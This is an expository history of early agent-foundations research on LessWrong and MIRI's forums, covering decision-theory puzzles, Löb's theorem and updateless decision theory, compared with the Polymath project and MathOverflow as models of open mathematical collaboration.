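# How Open Online Collaboration Shaped Early Formal Alignment Research

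## Where the work was done and the logic it used

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealised agents should decide, how they can reason about themselves, and how they should handle uncertainty about logic. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a program. From 2009 a small group of amateurs, students and professional researchers developed much of the subject on mailing lists, blogs and forums, mainly on LessWrong, a group blog and forum that opened in February of that year. Two better-known efforts to do mathematics in public also began in 2009: Polymath, a series of projects in which mathematicians attack an open problem together in blog comments, and MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematics. The LessWrong contributors had less earlier work to build on. Philosophers had argued about decision theory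 for decades, but many of the group's questions had no agreed statement, so part of the work was deciding what to prove.

### What the contributors were after

Early formal alignment researchers wanted an exact account of how an ideal agent would decide, and many of them thought a safe advanced AI would need one. The fullest case for this came five years into the work, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked for a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. Nobody could ever run such a procedure, but it would define what practical methods are supposed to approximate.

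The task is easy to describe: list the actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the best. The second step is difficult because a deterministic program in a given situation will take exactly one action, so someone has to specify what the world would look like if the same program, running the same code, did something else. Soares and Fallenstein held that no satisfactory theory of this existed.

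MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by the same two researchers, addressed why one should not simply build the system and test it. It cited an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set an evolutionary search to design an oscillator. The search instead used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, a solution it could not have found on a simulated board. The agenda took computer chess as its model of success. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible continuations. No machine can finish that search, but it defines the ideal play that programmers' shortcuts should approximate. Before anyone had that idea, an intelligent observer could go badly wrong, as Edgar Allan Poe did in 1836 when he argued that no mere mechanism could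 play chess.

Some readers rejected the comparison. In the comments under *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), a LessWrong post, one of them argued that the first powerful AI systems would be patchworks of special techniques with little resemblance to the ideal models, and that time spent on those models was probably wasted. Someone who worked for MIRI replied that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, and that it is hard to say much about the realistic version before making progress on the easy one. The reply is reasonable about which version is easier, but it leaves open whether a solution to the easy version would carry over to the realistic one, which was the reader's complaint.

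### The people

Wei Dai came to the subject from cryptography (he wrote the code library Crypto++ and proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin) and from puzzles about probability in worlds that contain many copies of the same observer. In August 2009 he proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent chooses the best overall policy in advance instead of choosing the best act after each observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and LessWrong, developed his own timeless decision theory and wrote it up in 2010. Gary Drescher, author of the book *Good and Real* (2006), argued in LessWrong's comments and posed problems for the others. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging, one of the puzzles that prompted the most further work. In it, a stranger asks you to pay because you have lost a coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the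 stranger would have rewarded you, but only if you are someone who pays after losing.

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, restated such puzzles as exact claims about programs and proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) built on one of his proofs. Its six authors include Barasz; Yudkowsky; Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher; Patrick LaVictoire, known on LessWrong as orthonormal; and Paul Christiano, who also worked on how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

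### The venues

The discussion is older than LessWrong. On 15 January 1998, Dai announced everything-list, a mailing list for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. In March 2006 he sent it a message that he later described as an early form of UDT. The first email on a second list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), dates from 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Its users were futurists who had split off from an older list, the Extropians. One of them recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that the big topic was whether a generally intelligent machine would be safe by default. Yudkowsky, who ran the list, argued that it would be dangerous. Dai also posted there in July 2008, under the heading "prove your source code".

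LessWrong drew both groups, along with readers of the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky had written the posts that seeded the new site. Dai gave his reasons for moving in *everything-list and the Singularity* (2010), a farewell of sorts to his old list. He had wanted a different audience for his ideas and found that LessWrong's format suited them. Readers could vote on posts and comments, threaded comments made arguments easier to follow, and members held each other to fairly strict standards of clarity and logic. His first UDT post had gathered 142 comments by 2018. According to LessWrong's history page, activity on the site peaked between 2011 and 2013 and was lowest in 2016 and 2017.

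The public posts from these years record only part of the work, though. By April 2010 some contributors, including Drescher, Slepnev and Dai, were also writing to a private mailing list, "decision-theory-workshop". Slepnev gave outsiders a look at it in May 2011, when he posted one of Drescher's problems to LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). He asked whether the wider site could produce the insights such problems needed, or whether the list should "keep working as a small clique".

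MIRI then added in-person meetings. By March 2010, when it was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, it had already invited Dai to a small decision theory workshop. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), its main series of workshops for invited researchers began in November 2012, and the first produced the work on probability and mathematical truth that Christiano was still developing a year later.

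A research forum followed, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* says launched on 4 November 2014, the day of its opening post, Fallenstein's *Welcome!* (2014). Anyone could read it, but only invited people could write. Fallenstein hoped MIRI could release results faster to readers who knew the background, since explaining to strangers why a result mattered often took more effort than writing down the mathematics. On 18 March 2015 MIRI publicly announced it as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and began to accept outside contributions. In *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), LaVictoire said many early users came from the closed email group or had written relevant LessWrong posts. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists existing articles by Slepnev, Fallenstein, Christiano and LaVictoire. The move was partly due to embarrassment, because academics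 MIRI had sent to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

The last of these venues, the Alignment Forum, opened in beta in July 2018 and fully on 29 October. It deliberately widened the old forum's scope to bring together researchers from several schools of alignment, as agent foundations was by then one approach among several (*Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, 2018). *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) explained the compromise between open and closed participation. Only members can post directly, but every post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and members can promote good outside comments to the forum. The new site took over the old forum's contents and web addresses. As its third birthday approached, several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts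 there, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021).

### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the early argument centered on Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record puts two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already guessed what you will do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

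If the guess is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. Yet the predictor makes its guess before you choose, and whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given that it takes that action, so it takes one box. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action causes, so it takes both. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger (2021) calls causal decision theory the dominant view among working decision theorists.

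Most of the LessWrong contributors wanted the million, but they did not simply adopt the evidential theory. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate why with a blackmail case. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher sends it a request for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. The message explains all this. An evidential agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, and if it refuses, there is one, so it pays. The payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Because the agent is one that pays, it receives the request whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

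The causal theory has its own embarrassment in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. With a common choice of payoffs, your own listed first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3p to you and defecting 1 + 4p, so defecting is better for every value of p. (Soares and Fallenstein use 2, 1, 3 and 0 in place of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The outcomes rank in the same order, and the argument is the same.)

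If the players are two identical deterministic programs, they must act alike, so each gets 3 or each gets 1. A causal reasoner still defects, because neither program's choice causes the other's, and many decision theorists think this is correct. Soares and Fallenstein object that the calculation holds p fixed while varying the agent's own choice, so it gives weight to the payoffs 5 and 0, which are logically impossible here. The objection doesn't require perfect copies. If the other player matches your action 90% of the time, cooperating averages 2.7 with the payoffs above and defecting averages 1.4. Cooperating has the higher average whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7.

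### Programs that know their own source code

When the players are programs, "the other player can predict me" means exactly that each program receives the other's source code as input. If both programs ran that code to see what the other does, neither would finish, because each would be waiting on a simulation of the other. The contributors therefore had their programs search for proofs about each other, since a proof can settle what a program does without running it.

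A program that asks "will my opponent cooperate with me?" also needs a description of "me". It cannot simply contain a copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain a further copy, and so on. The way round this, which programmers call quining, is to store an incomplete text together with instructions for completing it. English allows the same trick:

> Write these words once plainly and once in quotation marks: "Write these words once plainly and once in quotation marks:"

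Anyone who follows the instruction writes out a copy of it. Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes this method. For any computation that a programmer can define on a program's source code, there is a program that performs that computation on its own source code.

Arithmetic has a counterpart, in which each formula is assigned a code number so that statements about formulas can be expressed as statements about numbers. The diagonal lemma then guarantees that for any property of formulas expressible in arithmetic, there is a sentence S for which one can prove "S holds exactly when S has that property". Barasz and colleagues use "quining" loosely for both techniques.

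### Löb's theorem

Most of these proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite string of symbols that can be checked mechanically, so "A has a proof in PA" is itself a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write this statement as □A and read the box as "PA proves". □A is a different statement from A. If PA's axioms are true, then everything PA proves is true, but PA cannot in general prove □A → A.

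Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that PA proves □A → A exactly when it proves A. This seems backwards because "if A is provable, then A is true" looks far weaker than "A is true". The proof uses three facts about the box. First, if PA proves A, it also proves □A. Second, PA can derive □B from □(A → B) and □A. Third, PA proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside PA.

Assume, then, that PA proves □A → A.

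1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S for which PA proves that S is equivalent to (□S → A).
2. PA therefore proves S → (□S → A). Putting this under the box and chaining gives □S → (□□S → □A).
3. PA also proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □A.
4. Adding the assumption, PA proves □S → A.
5. That is the very statement equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and hence □S.
6. From □S and step 4, PA proves A.

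When A is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem implies Gödel's result that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. If PA proved that "0 = 1" has no proof, it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem was both a tool and an obstacle for agent foundations. A program that acts on finding a proof can make an implication of the form □A → A true by its own construction, and A then follows by the theorem. Slepnev's cooperation result works this way. The obstacle appears when an agent wants to rewrite itself. Before approving a successor that acts on whatever it proves in PA, the agent would like to know that the successor's conclusions will be true, which requires □A → A for statements nobody has proved yet. But if the agent also reasons in PA, it can prove that implication only for statements PA already proves. Fallenstein's opening post for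 the MIRI forum listed this "Löbian obstacle" first among the forum's topics.

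## How Polymath and MathOverflow produce mathematics

Polymath and MathOverflow are a good comparison for the LessWrong work because almost everything on them happened in writing, so researchers could later count who did what. Most of their users also had the advantage of coming from a profession that already shared a notation and a literature.

### Gowers's proposal

On 26 January 2009 Michael Nielsen, who had helped pioneer quantum computing and was writing a book on the future of science, posted a talk predicting that internet tools would make much larger scientific collaborations possible. The next day Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, responded on his own blog by offering to try it. Barany (2010) reconstructed this sequence from the blogs' timestamps in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, a sociological study of the project.

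Mathematicians had collaborated in large numbers before, for instance on the classification of finite simple groups, and thousands of PCs had searched for large primes. But jobs like these can be divided into parts that people or machines handle separately. Gowers asked about a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", in a passage Nielsen quoted in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* He wanted many people to work on such a problem together in a single conversation.

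Gowers proposed twelve ground rules. After several days of comments, including long ones from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, there were fifteen. The oddest rule for a mathematician was that nobody should write anything that required going away to calculate on paper. Gowers feared that people would otherwise do the real work in private and come back with reports, when the point was to show everyone's thinking. Barany found that participants treated this more as a guiding principle than as a strict rule.

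The organisers later restated the rules for all projects in the polymath blog's *General polymath rules*. The ideal comment is a "quantum of progress", meaning one new insight that is small enough for the others to absorb. A reason why some approach fails counts as an insight. Participants should post as soon as somebody else could take over from where they are, even if their thoughts are tentative or wrong. Anyone who plans to think alone for a long time should tell the others, who may know something that would save the effort. Any resulting paper appears under a shared pseudonym.

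### The problem

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which people often explain with noughts and crosses. Each of the nine squares has a two-digit label, from 11 to 33, giving its row and then its column. A "combinatorial line" is the set of squares you get from a template containing at least one x by replacing every x with 1, then 2, then 3. The template 1x gives the top row: 11, 12, 13. The template x2 gives the middle column, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. No template gives the other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, so it isn't a combinatorial line.

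You can fill at most six squares without completing a line, because each of the three rows needs at least one gap. Leaving 11, 23 and 32 empty achieves six, since every line then has a gap.

For longer strings of digits, a template such as 1x3x2 still picks out three strings, now from the 3ⁿ strings of length n. If cₙ is the size of the largest set of these strings that contains no complete line, the theorem is that cₙ/3ⁿ tends to zero as n grows. This means that for any fixed share, such as one per cent, every set containing that share of the strings must include a complete line once the strings are long enough. The same holds for an alphabet of any fixed size.

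Furstenberg and Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. Their method gave no usable bound on how long the strings have to be, according to the abstract of a participant's talk in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar I*. Gowers asked for a combinatorial proof of the three-digit case using a strategy he had outlined or, failing that, an explanation of why the strategy was unlikely to work.

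So the participants began with an exact statement that they knew to be true. Their method could be wrong, but they did not risk spending a month on a claim that was false or that nobody could formulate, a risk that the people arguing about Newcomb's problem on LessWrong that same year did face.

### Six weeks in the comments

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February with a description of the problem and 38 brief observations to get people started. Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"* reports that six people left 24 comments in the first 24 hours. They were four mathematics professors, a graduate student and a high-school teacher, living in four countries. Four days after the opening, Tao started a second discussion on his own blog about the exact values of cₙ for small n. From then on there were in effect two projects, one looking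 for the proof and the other working out small cases and related quantities.

A blog lists comments in the order people write them, but proofs don't develop in that order. At more than twenty comments a day this became a practical problem, and much of Barany's study is about how the participants dealt with it. Gowers asked people to number their comments so that later ones could refer to them. When he and Tao divided the discussion among several posts, after much debate and a poll, they started each new thread at a fresh multiple of 100 so that no number would appear twice. Once the numbering had reached the 800s, and after another poll, Gowers switched on nested replies, which made it easier to see which comments had drawn a response. Gowers also used the numbers on 24 February, when he announced that he had "got it" and would post the details after his lecture as comment 812, if nobody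 had taken that number.

The two hosts also did a lot of editorial work. About every hundred comments, one of them summarised the thread and turned loose ideas into mathematical statements, according to Aron's New Scientist article *How to build the global mathematics brain* (2011). Nielsen set up a wiki for background material. Barany thinks participants used it less for live research than they might have, and that it would have mattered more if Gowers and Tao had not been picking out the promising ideas as they went.

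Notation caused surprisingly little trouble. Gowers set out his conventions in the opening posts, using those of the fields in which he and many of the others already worked, so commenters rarely had to invent symbols. Few clashes arose even after the discussion split. Typesetting caused more trouble. The blogging software, WordPress, could display formulas written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language of mathematics, but not always as mathematicians expected, and only a blog's owner could correct a comment after it was posted. One participant had to explain that a cartoon face in his comment was meant to be the number 48 in brackets.

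According to Barany, the format favoured ideas that someone could explain passably well in a comment, and approaches that others couldn't grasp in that form risked dying out. Tables of bounds for small cases did well, but it isn't known how many good ideas went unposted because they were too long.

On 10 March Gowers announced that he was confident they had a proof. It had taken 37 days and covered the full theorem, for alphabets of every size, although he had asked only about three-letter alphabets. Turning it into a paper took until October, partly because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*.

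### Who did the work

The published head counts for Polymath1 vary a good deal.

| Period or study | People | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours (Nielsen) | 6 | 24 |
| First week (Nielsen) | about 14 | nearly 300 |
| To 10 March (Nielsen) | 27 | about 800 |
| Cranshaw and Kittur's study | 39 | 1,228 |

Nielsen's figures cover only mathematical comments, so his figure for the first week excludes people who wrote only about how the collaboration was going. From the project's timeline, he later counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions, which is a lot for a piece of mathematics but very few compared with Wikipedia. Gowers was delighted with the pace, and said after a few days that the process was to normal research as driving is to pushing a car. But the turnout disappointed him, because he had expected dozens of contributors. Nielsen quotes him as saying that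 the number had "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how much the other participants had mattered. In *The Polymath Project*, they mapped how the comments related to one another and ranked them by importance to the final proof. A small percentage of the users had written most of the material, with Gowers and Tao the most prolific. But almost everybody had contributed something influential, and academic seniority did not predict whose comments would matter. One contributor, Jason Dyer, was a mathematics teacher in Arizona who could not follow all of the advanced arguments. He worked on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid. The puzzle did not bear on the main problem in the way he and others had suspected, but Aron reports that his work on it still contributed significantly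 to the proof.

Cranshaw attributed some of the success to fame, since graduate students can rarely work with two Fields medallists. Tao disagreed, and said that a project only needs someone willing to spend a fair amount of time keeping the discussion organised and coherent. A single project that had both fame and organisation can't settle the question, which matters for LessWrong because it could hope to supply only the organisation.

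Cranshaw also wanted readers to vote on comments so that latecomers would not have to read everything in order. LessWrong already had voting. When the polymath blog tried it in the summer of 2009, the organisers meant a thumbs-up to mark a useful comment and a thumbs-down to mark an argument that needed work, but people used them to show what they liked and disliked. Tao replaced the thumbs with ticks and crosses, and another commenter pointed out that six votes mean little if you don't know how many people read the comment.

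Later projects let researchers check whether Polymath1 was typical. In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) collected every post from five Polymath projects that had led to a peer-reviewed paper (1, 4, 5, 8 and 15). Each had between 57 and 199 contributors and between 545 and 3,363 posts. The most active tenth of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the posts in every project except Polymath4, a search for a fast and reliable way to generate large prime numbers, where it took the most active fifth to reach that share. Contributors also replied to people about as active as themselves more often than expected by chance.

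Gargiulo and colleagues argue that occasional visitors were still useful because they stimulated the most active members. Across the five projects, the number of posts in a day grew roughly as the number of people active that day raised to the power 1.46, so twice as many people went with about 2.75 times as many posts. The most active members also wrote more on days when more occasional contributors were around. But a promising idea could just as easily bring out both groups at once, and daily counts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

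They also tried to measure who changed the direction of the work. A post scored highly if its mathematical vocabulary differed from the posts just before it and resembled the posts that came after. The most active group produced more than its share of these posts in three of the projects. The next most active group did best in Polymath15, and the occasional contributors did best in Polymath5. This is evidence that a newcomer can redirect a discussion, but the score depends on which terms people picked up, and those can come from a bad idea too.

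Tao's "mini-polymaths" help to show whether effort was concentrated because of the blog format or because the problems were difficult. In each, volunteers used the same format to work on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Dozens of people took part in both kinds of project. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the two in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* and found that a smaller group dominated the work on research problems. This suggests that difficulty mattered more than format, though an Olympiad problem also requires much less reading beforehand. They also tested whether algorithms and graduate students in applied mathematics could identify the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The algorithms beat chance and did about as well as the students, and the text of a comment predicted highlights better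 than the reactions to it did.

The third mini-polymath shows in detail what people post. Its problem concerns a line that turns about one point in a finite set until it hits another, which then becomes the pivot. The task is to show that some starting position makes the line use every point as a pivot infinitely often. Twenty-seven people solved it in 74 minutes with 174 comments. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, sorted the comments by their main activity. A third gave examples or counterexamples and a fifth made conjectures, while only 14 per cent dealt with strategies for the proof. Another 10 per cent developed concepts, and the rest were clarifications, cross-references and friendly remarks. The contest problem used the name "windmill" for the process, and several people pictured a sail that sticks out on only one side of the pivot.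 This led them to apparent counterexamples to a true statement, a mistake they could correct by checking the official wording.

### How MathOverflow works

MathOverflow users work on separate questions rather than a shared project. Each question has its own page, with answers below it and short comments under each answer. Readers vote questions and answers up or down, and the votes contribute to each user's public reputation score. The asker can mark one answer as accepted. Users with enough reputation can edit other people's posts, so a page can keep improving after the discussion ends. The rules favour precise questions with clear answers, and moderators enforce them fairly strictly, which some users complain about. Arguments over how to run the site go to a separate site, meta.mathoverflow.

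Ursula Martin, a group theorist, and Alison Pease reproduced a typical exchange from April 2011. It began with a question about long chains of subgroups. A group is roughly the set of symmetries of an object. Derek Holt answered with a construction that used an odd prime number q. Within the hour Jack Schmidt asked why q had to be odd, and two hours later Holt agreed that it didn't. William DeMeo then thanked Holt and said he would take his word for now and convince himself later. The exchange worked because everyone involved knew the same groups.

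MathOverflow encourages users to post under their real names, and many know one another professionally. Martin and Pease cite work by the psychologists Tausczik and Pennebaker, who found that a contributor's publications and reputation on the site each independently predicted how highly others rated their posts. The more experienced contributors were more likely to say they wanted to help, and all of them also wanted to build their reputations. By 2013 the site had about 23,000 users, when estimates of the number of mathematicians worldwide ranged from 80,000 to 350,000, depending on the definition.

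### A hundred questions about groups

In *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, Martin and Pease (2013) studied the mathematics on MathOverflow rather than user behaviour. They took 100 questions tagged "group theory", one of the site's five most common subject tags, from July 2010 and April 2011. To classify the questions, they started with a few categories, added a new one whenever a question didn't fit, and merged the results at the end.

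| Kind of question | Share | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 36% | Whether, or when, a statement is true |
| What is this | 28% | What people know about some object or phenomenon |
| Example | 14% | An object with given properties |
| Formula | 5% | A formula or a way to compute something |
| Different proof | 5% | Another route to a known result |
| Reference | 4% | Where a result appears in print |
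| Perplexed | 3% | Help with a difficulty or an apparent contradiction |
| Motivation | 3% | Why something is true or interesting |
| Other | 2% | Moderators closed these as duplicates or off topic |

In 78 per cent of cases, the person asking on MathOverflow got a reasonable answer to the original question, and in another 12 per cent they got a partial or otherwise helpful one. Together these make up the 90 per cent success rate that the study is known for. Martin and Pease suggest that the rate is high partly because people had learned to ask the kind of question the site could handle. The rate therefore measures how well users matched questions to the site at least as much as how well the site solves problems.

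A typical answer offered a few facts or a short chain of reasoning rather than a proof, and supported them by pointing to the literature or to things the others could be expected to know. Citations appeared in 56 per cent of the responses. Sometimes the answerer had found a paper that the questioner had missed. In other cases the paper did not state the result, and it took an expert to see that it followed from an intermediate step or from an example included for some other purpose. Explicit examples of groups appeared in 34 per cent of the responses. People often hedged and invited correction, and in 37 per cent of the discussions somebody acknowledged an error and corrected it. Martin and Pease noted that they had counted discussions of errors and did not know how many errors there were.

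They concluded that the site works mainly by pooling what people already know. Users contribute facts and short inferences, which combine into something none of them had separately. Some of this knowledge never appears in journals, such as why people abandoned a promising approach. Group theory suits this process especially well because it has more than a century of literature and good software, so the percentages might be lower in a younger subject.

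Martin and Pease saw little serious disagreement in their sample and little effort to form new concepts or definitions, even though such effort is a large part of developing new mathematics. A preliminary look at other technical areas of the site suggested the same. The comparison with LessWrong fits least well here, because forming definitions was a large part of the work there.

### Both sites in 2025 and 2026

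Polymath continued intermittently for years, reaching sixteen projects by 2021 according to Gargiulo and colleagues. Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in 2024, was also open to anyone, but it moved the work out of blog comments and used a proof assistant to check contributions. Polymath began on *Gowers's Weblog*, which now has a good deal about AI. In May 2026 Gowers wrote there that everyone kept having to raise their estimate of what language models can do in mathematics. In August, a few days after OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major problems, he asked what sort of mathematics the models are good at.

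As of October 2025, MathOverflow's policy, *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, requires the mathematics in a post to come from a human. Moderators will probably delete anything they judge to be AI-generated, along with the reputation it earned, and repeat offenders risk suspension. Users may still use a model to polish their grammar or translate their writing if they disclose it.

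One of the stated reasons was that AI could not consistently answer the site's typical questions. That reason is weaker now. The other reasons don't depend on how capable the models are. People who post on MathOverflow want an answer that a human expert has vetted, and they could have asked a chatbot themselves. But someone who can get a reference, a known example or an explanation of an unfamiliar object from a model has less reason to post at all, and questions of those three kinds made up nearly half of Martin and Pease's sample.

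## Building a theory in public posts: updateless decision theory

The LessWrong contributors who worked out updateless decision theory (UDT) started with a puzzle whose answer they disagreed about, whereas the mathematicians in the first Polymath project knew from the start what they had to prove. Over the next two years, the LessWrong contributors proposed a rule, found a case it handled badly, changed the rule, and then found another bad case.

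### The puzzle

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, added dollar amounts to the puzzle about the lost coin toss. The stranger is Omega, a stock character on LessWrong who predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

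0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But you first hear about the game after the toss, when you already know that the coin fell tails. Paying now just costs you $100.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. You had no warning of the game, so you couldn't have signed a contract with a $1,000 penalty for refusing. Omega will never come back, so you can't be building a reputation. A postscript makes the coin deterministic, so readers who believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics can't suppose that another version of them is collecting the $10,000.

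Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once they know the coin landed tails, although both would have agreed if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, how early depends on the theory. If Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent, a causal agent will commit to paying only before the scan, because afterwards its choice can't affect what Omega saw. An evidential agent will still commit after the scan, as long as it hasn't learned how the coin landed, because it treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction.

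In the comments, people who would pay argued from the case where the coin lands heads. Suppose Omega tells you it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted you would refuse to pay on tails. You would wish you were the kind of person who pays, so you should be that kind of person now. Opponents answered that the coin had already landed, and that someone Omega is asking for money no longer faces even odds. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (July 2009), a LessWrong poster called the puzzle the "biggest hornet's nest" they had seen on the site and asked the people who would pay where the two 0.5s in their calculation came from. It's a good question, because anyone who accepts that the coin fell tails gives heads a probability of zero.

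Commenters also changed the story. In one version, only two $100 lottery tickets are left, one of them worth $10,000. Your neighbour buys one for you while you are out, it loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people who answered thought you owed him the money, but some pointed out that you have to go on living next to him. Another commenter invented No-mega, who is as honest as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

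One reply was that you need only commit to paying in the exact situation Nesov described, and that once Omega is standing in front of you, No-mega is no longer a serious possibility. But an agent that uses what it has just learned about Omega needs a reason not to use what it has just learned about the coin. Choosing a policy "in advance" requires specifying in advance of what, and the contributors never fully agreed on an answer.

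### Dai's first version

On 13 August 2009 Dai proposed a general rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He wrote that he had combined ideas from the forum with some of his own because there seemed "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing his timeless decision theory soon.

Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and a string, X, containing everything you remember and perceive. You must choose an output string, Y. You can't just answer "run S", because the question is what S should be.

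If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with that input receives Y. A program that calls different code also receives Y if that code always gives the same output as S. Dai treated the physical world as one more program with S running somewhere inside it. So when the agent evaluates choosing Y, it considers everything that follows from the mathematical fact that S returns Y on input X, including the result of any simulation that a predictor runs.

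The agent has a list of world programs that it cares about and a utility function, U, over the ways they might run. Each possible way for all of them to run is a combined history, E. For each output the agent might give, it estimates how likely each history would be, using what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote this subroutine as a function M and stated the rule as a formula. On receiving X, the agent returns the Y with the highest value of

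EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

The theory is "updateless" because the agent never revises the probabilities of its worlds. An ordinary Bayesian who learns that the coin fell tails assigns the heads world zero probability. Dai's agent uses X only to work out which calls to S its choice determines. It can ignore any world that doesn't depend on that choice, but it can't ignore the heads world in counterfactual mugging, because Omega's prediction there depends on what S does when it sees tails.

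Dai worked through this case as a short Python program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends up with $0 or $10,100, which averages $5,050, and one that refuses has $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950. Paying can be the better choice even if Omega predicts poorly. The agent pays $100 half the time, which costs it $50 on average, and each percentage point that paying adds to the chance of Omega predicting payment is worth $50 on average. Paying is therefore better if it adds more than one point.

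A second example countered the worry that an agent like this could never learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent must state the probability of red before each draw, with a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The agent's best policy is to divide the number of red balls left by the total left, so it starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after drawing a red ball. A Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by updating, and the agent behaves as if it updates whenever doing so is the best policy.

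Dai acknowledged that nobody knew how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that an agent hasn't yet worked out, or how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder. McAllister noted that Dai had not gone into how M works, and his own formal statement didn't cover it either. This is a large gap, because if you can choose M freely, you can make the rule recommend almost any action.

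### The argument in the comments

Yudkowsky replied "Congratulations" and confirmed that Dai had found the central idea of timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky had withheld it partly for a PhD thesis and partly as a test for would-be AI researchers. Dai answered that an earlier hint would have saved people a lot of guessing. He had reached the idea differently, starting from the hypothesis that all mathematical structures exist, and had spent days polishing the post because he expected to have to defend it fiercely. Polymath's rules were meant to prevent this kind of delay.

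The delay also made the discussion harder to follow. One reader complained that people kept referring to timeless decision theory as if it were something definite, when it existed only in Yudkowsky's unpublished material. The reader asked what they thought they were talking about.

Another commenter offered a rival formulation, in which the world program calls an oracle that always returns the agent's future choice. The agent never looks inside the oracle. It substitutes each possible choice for the oracle's answer, runs the world program each time and picks the choice with the best outcome. This agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem, and it and its predictor can't get stuck simulating each other. Dai objected that the formulation left the hard part to the programmer, because an AI that met Omega in real life would first have to recognise that it should model the situation with an oracle.

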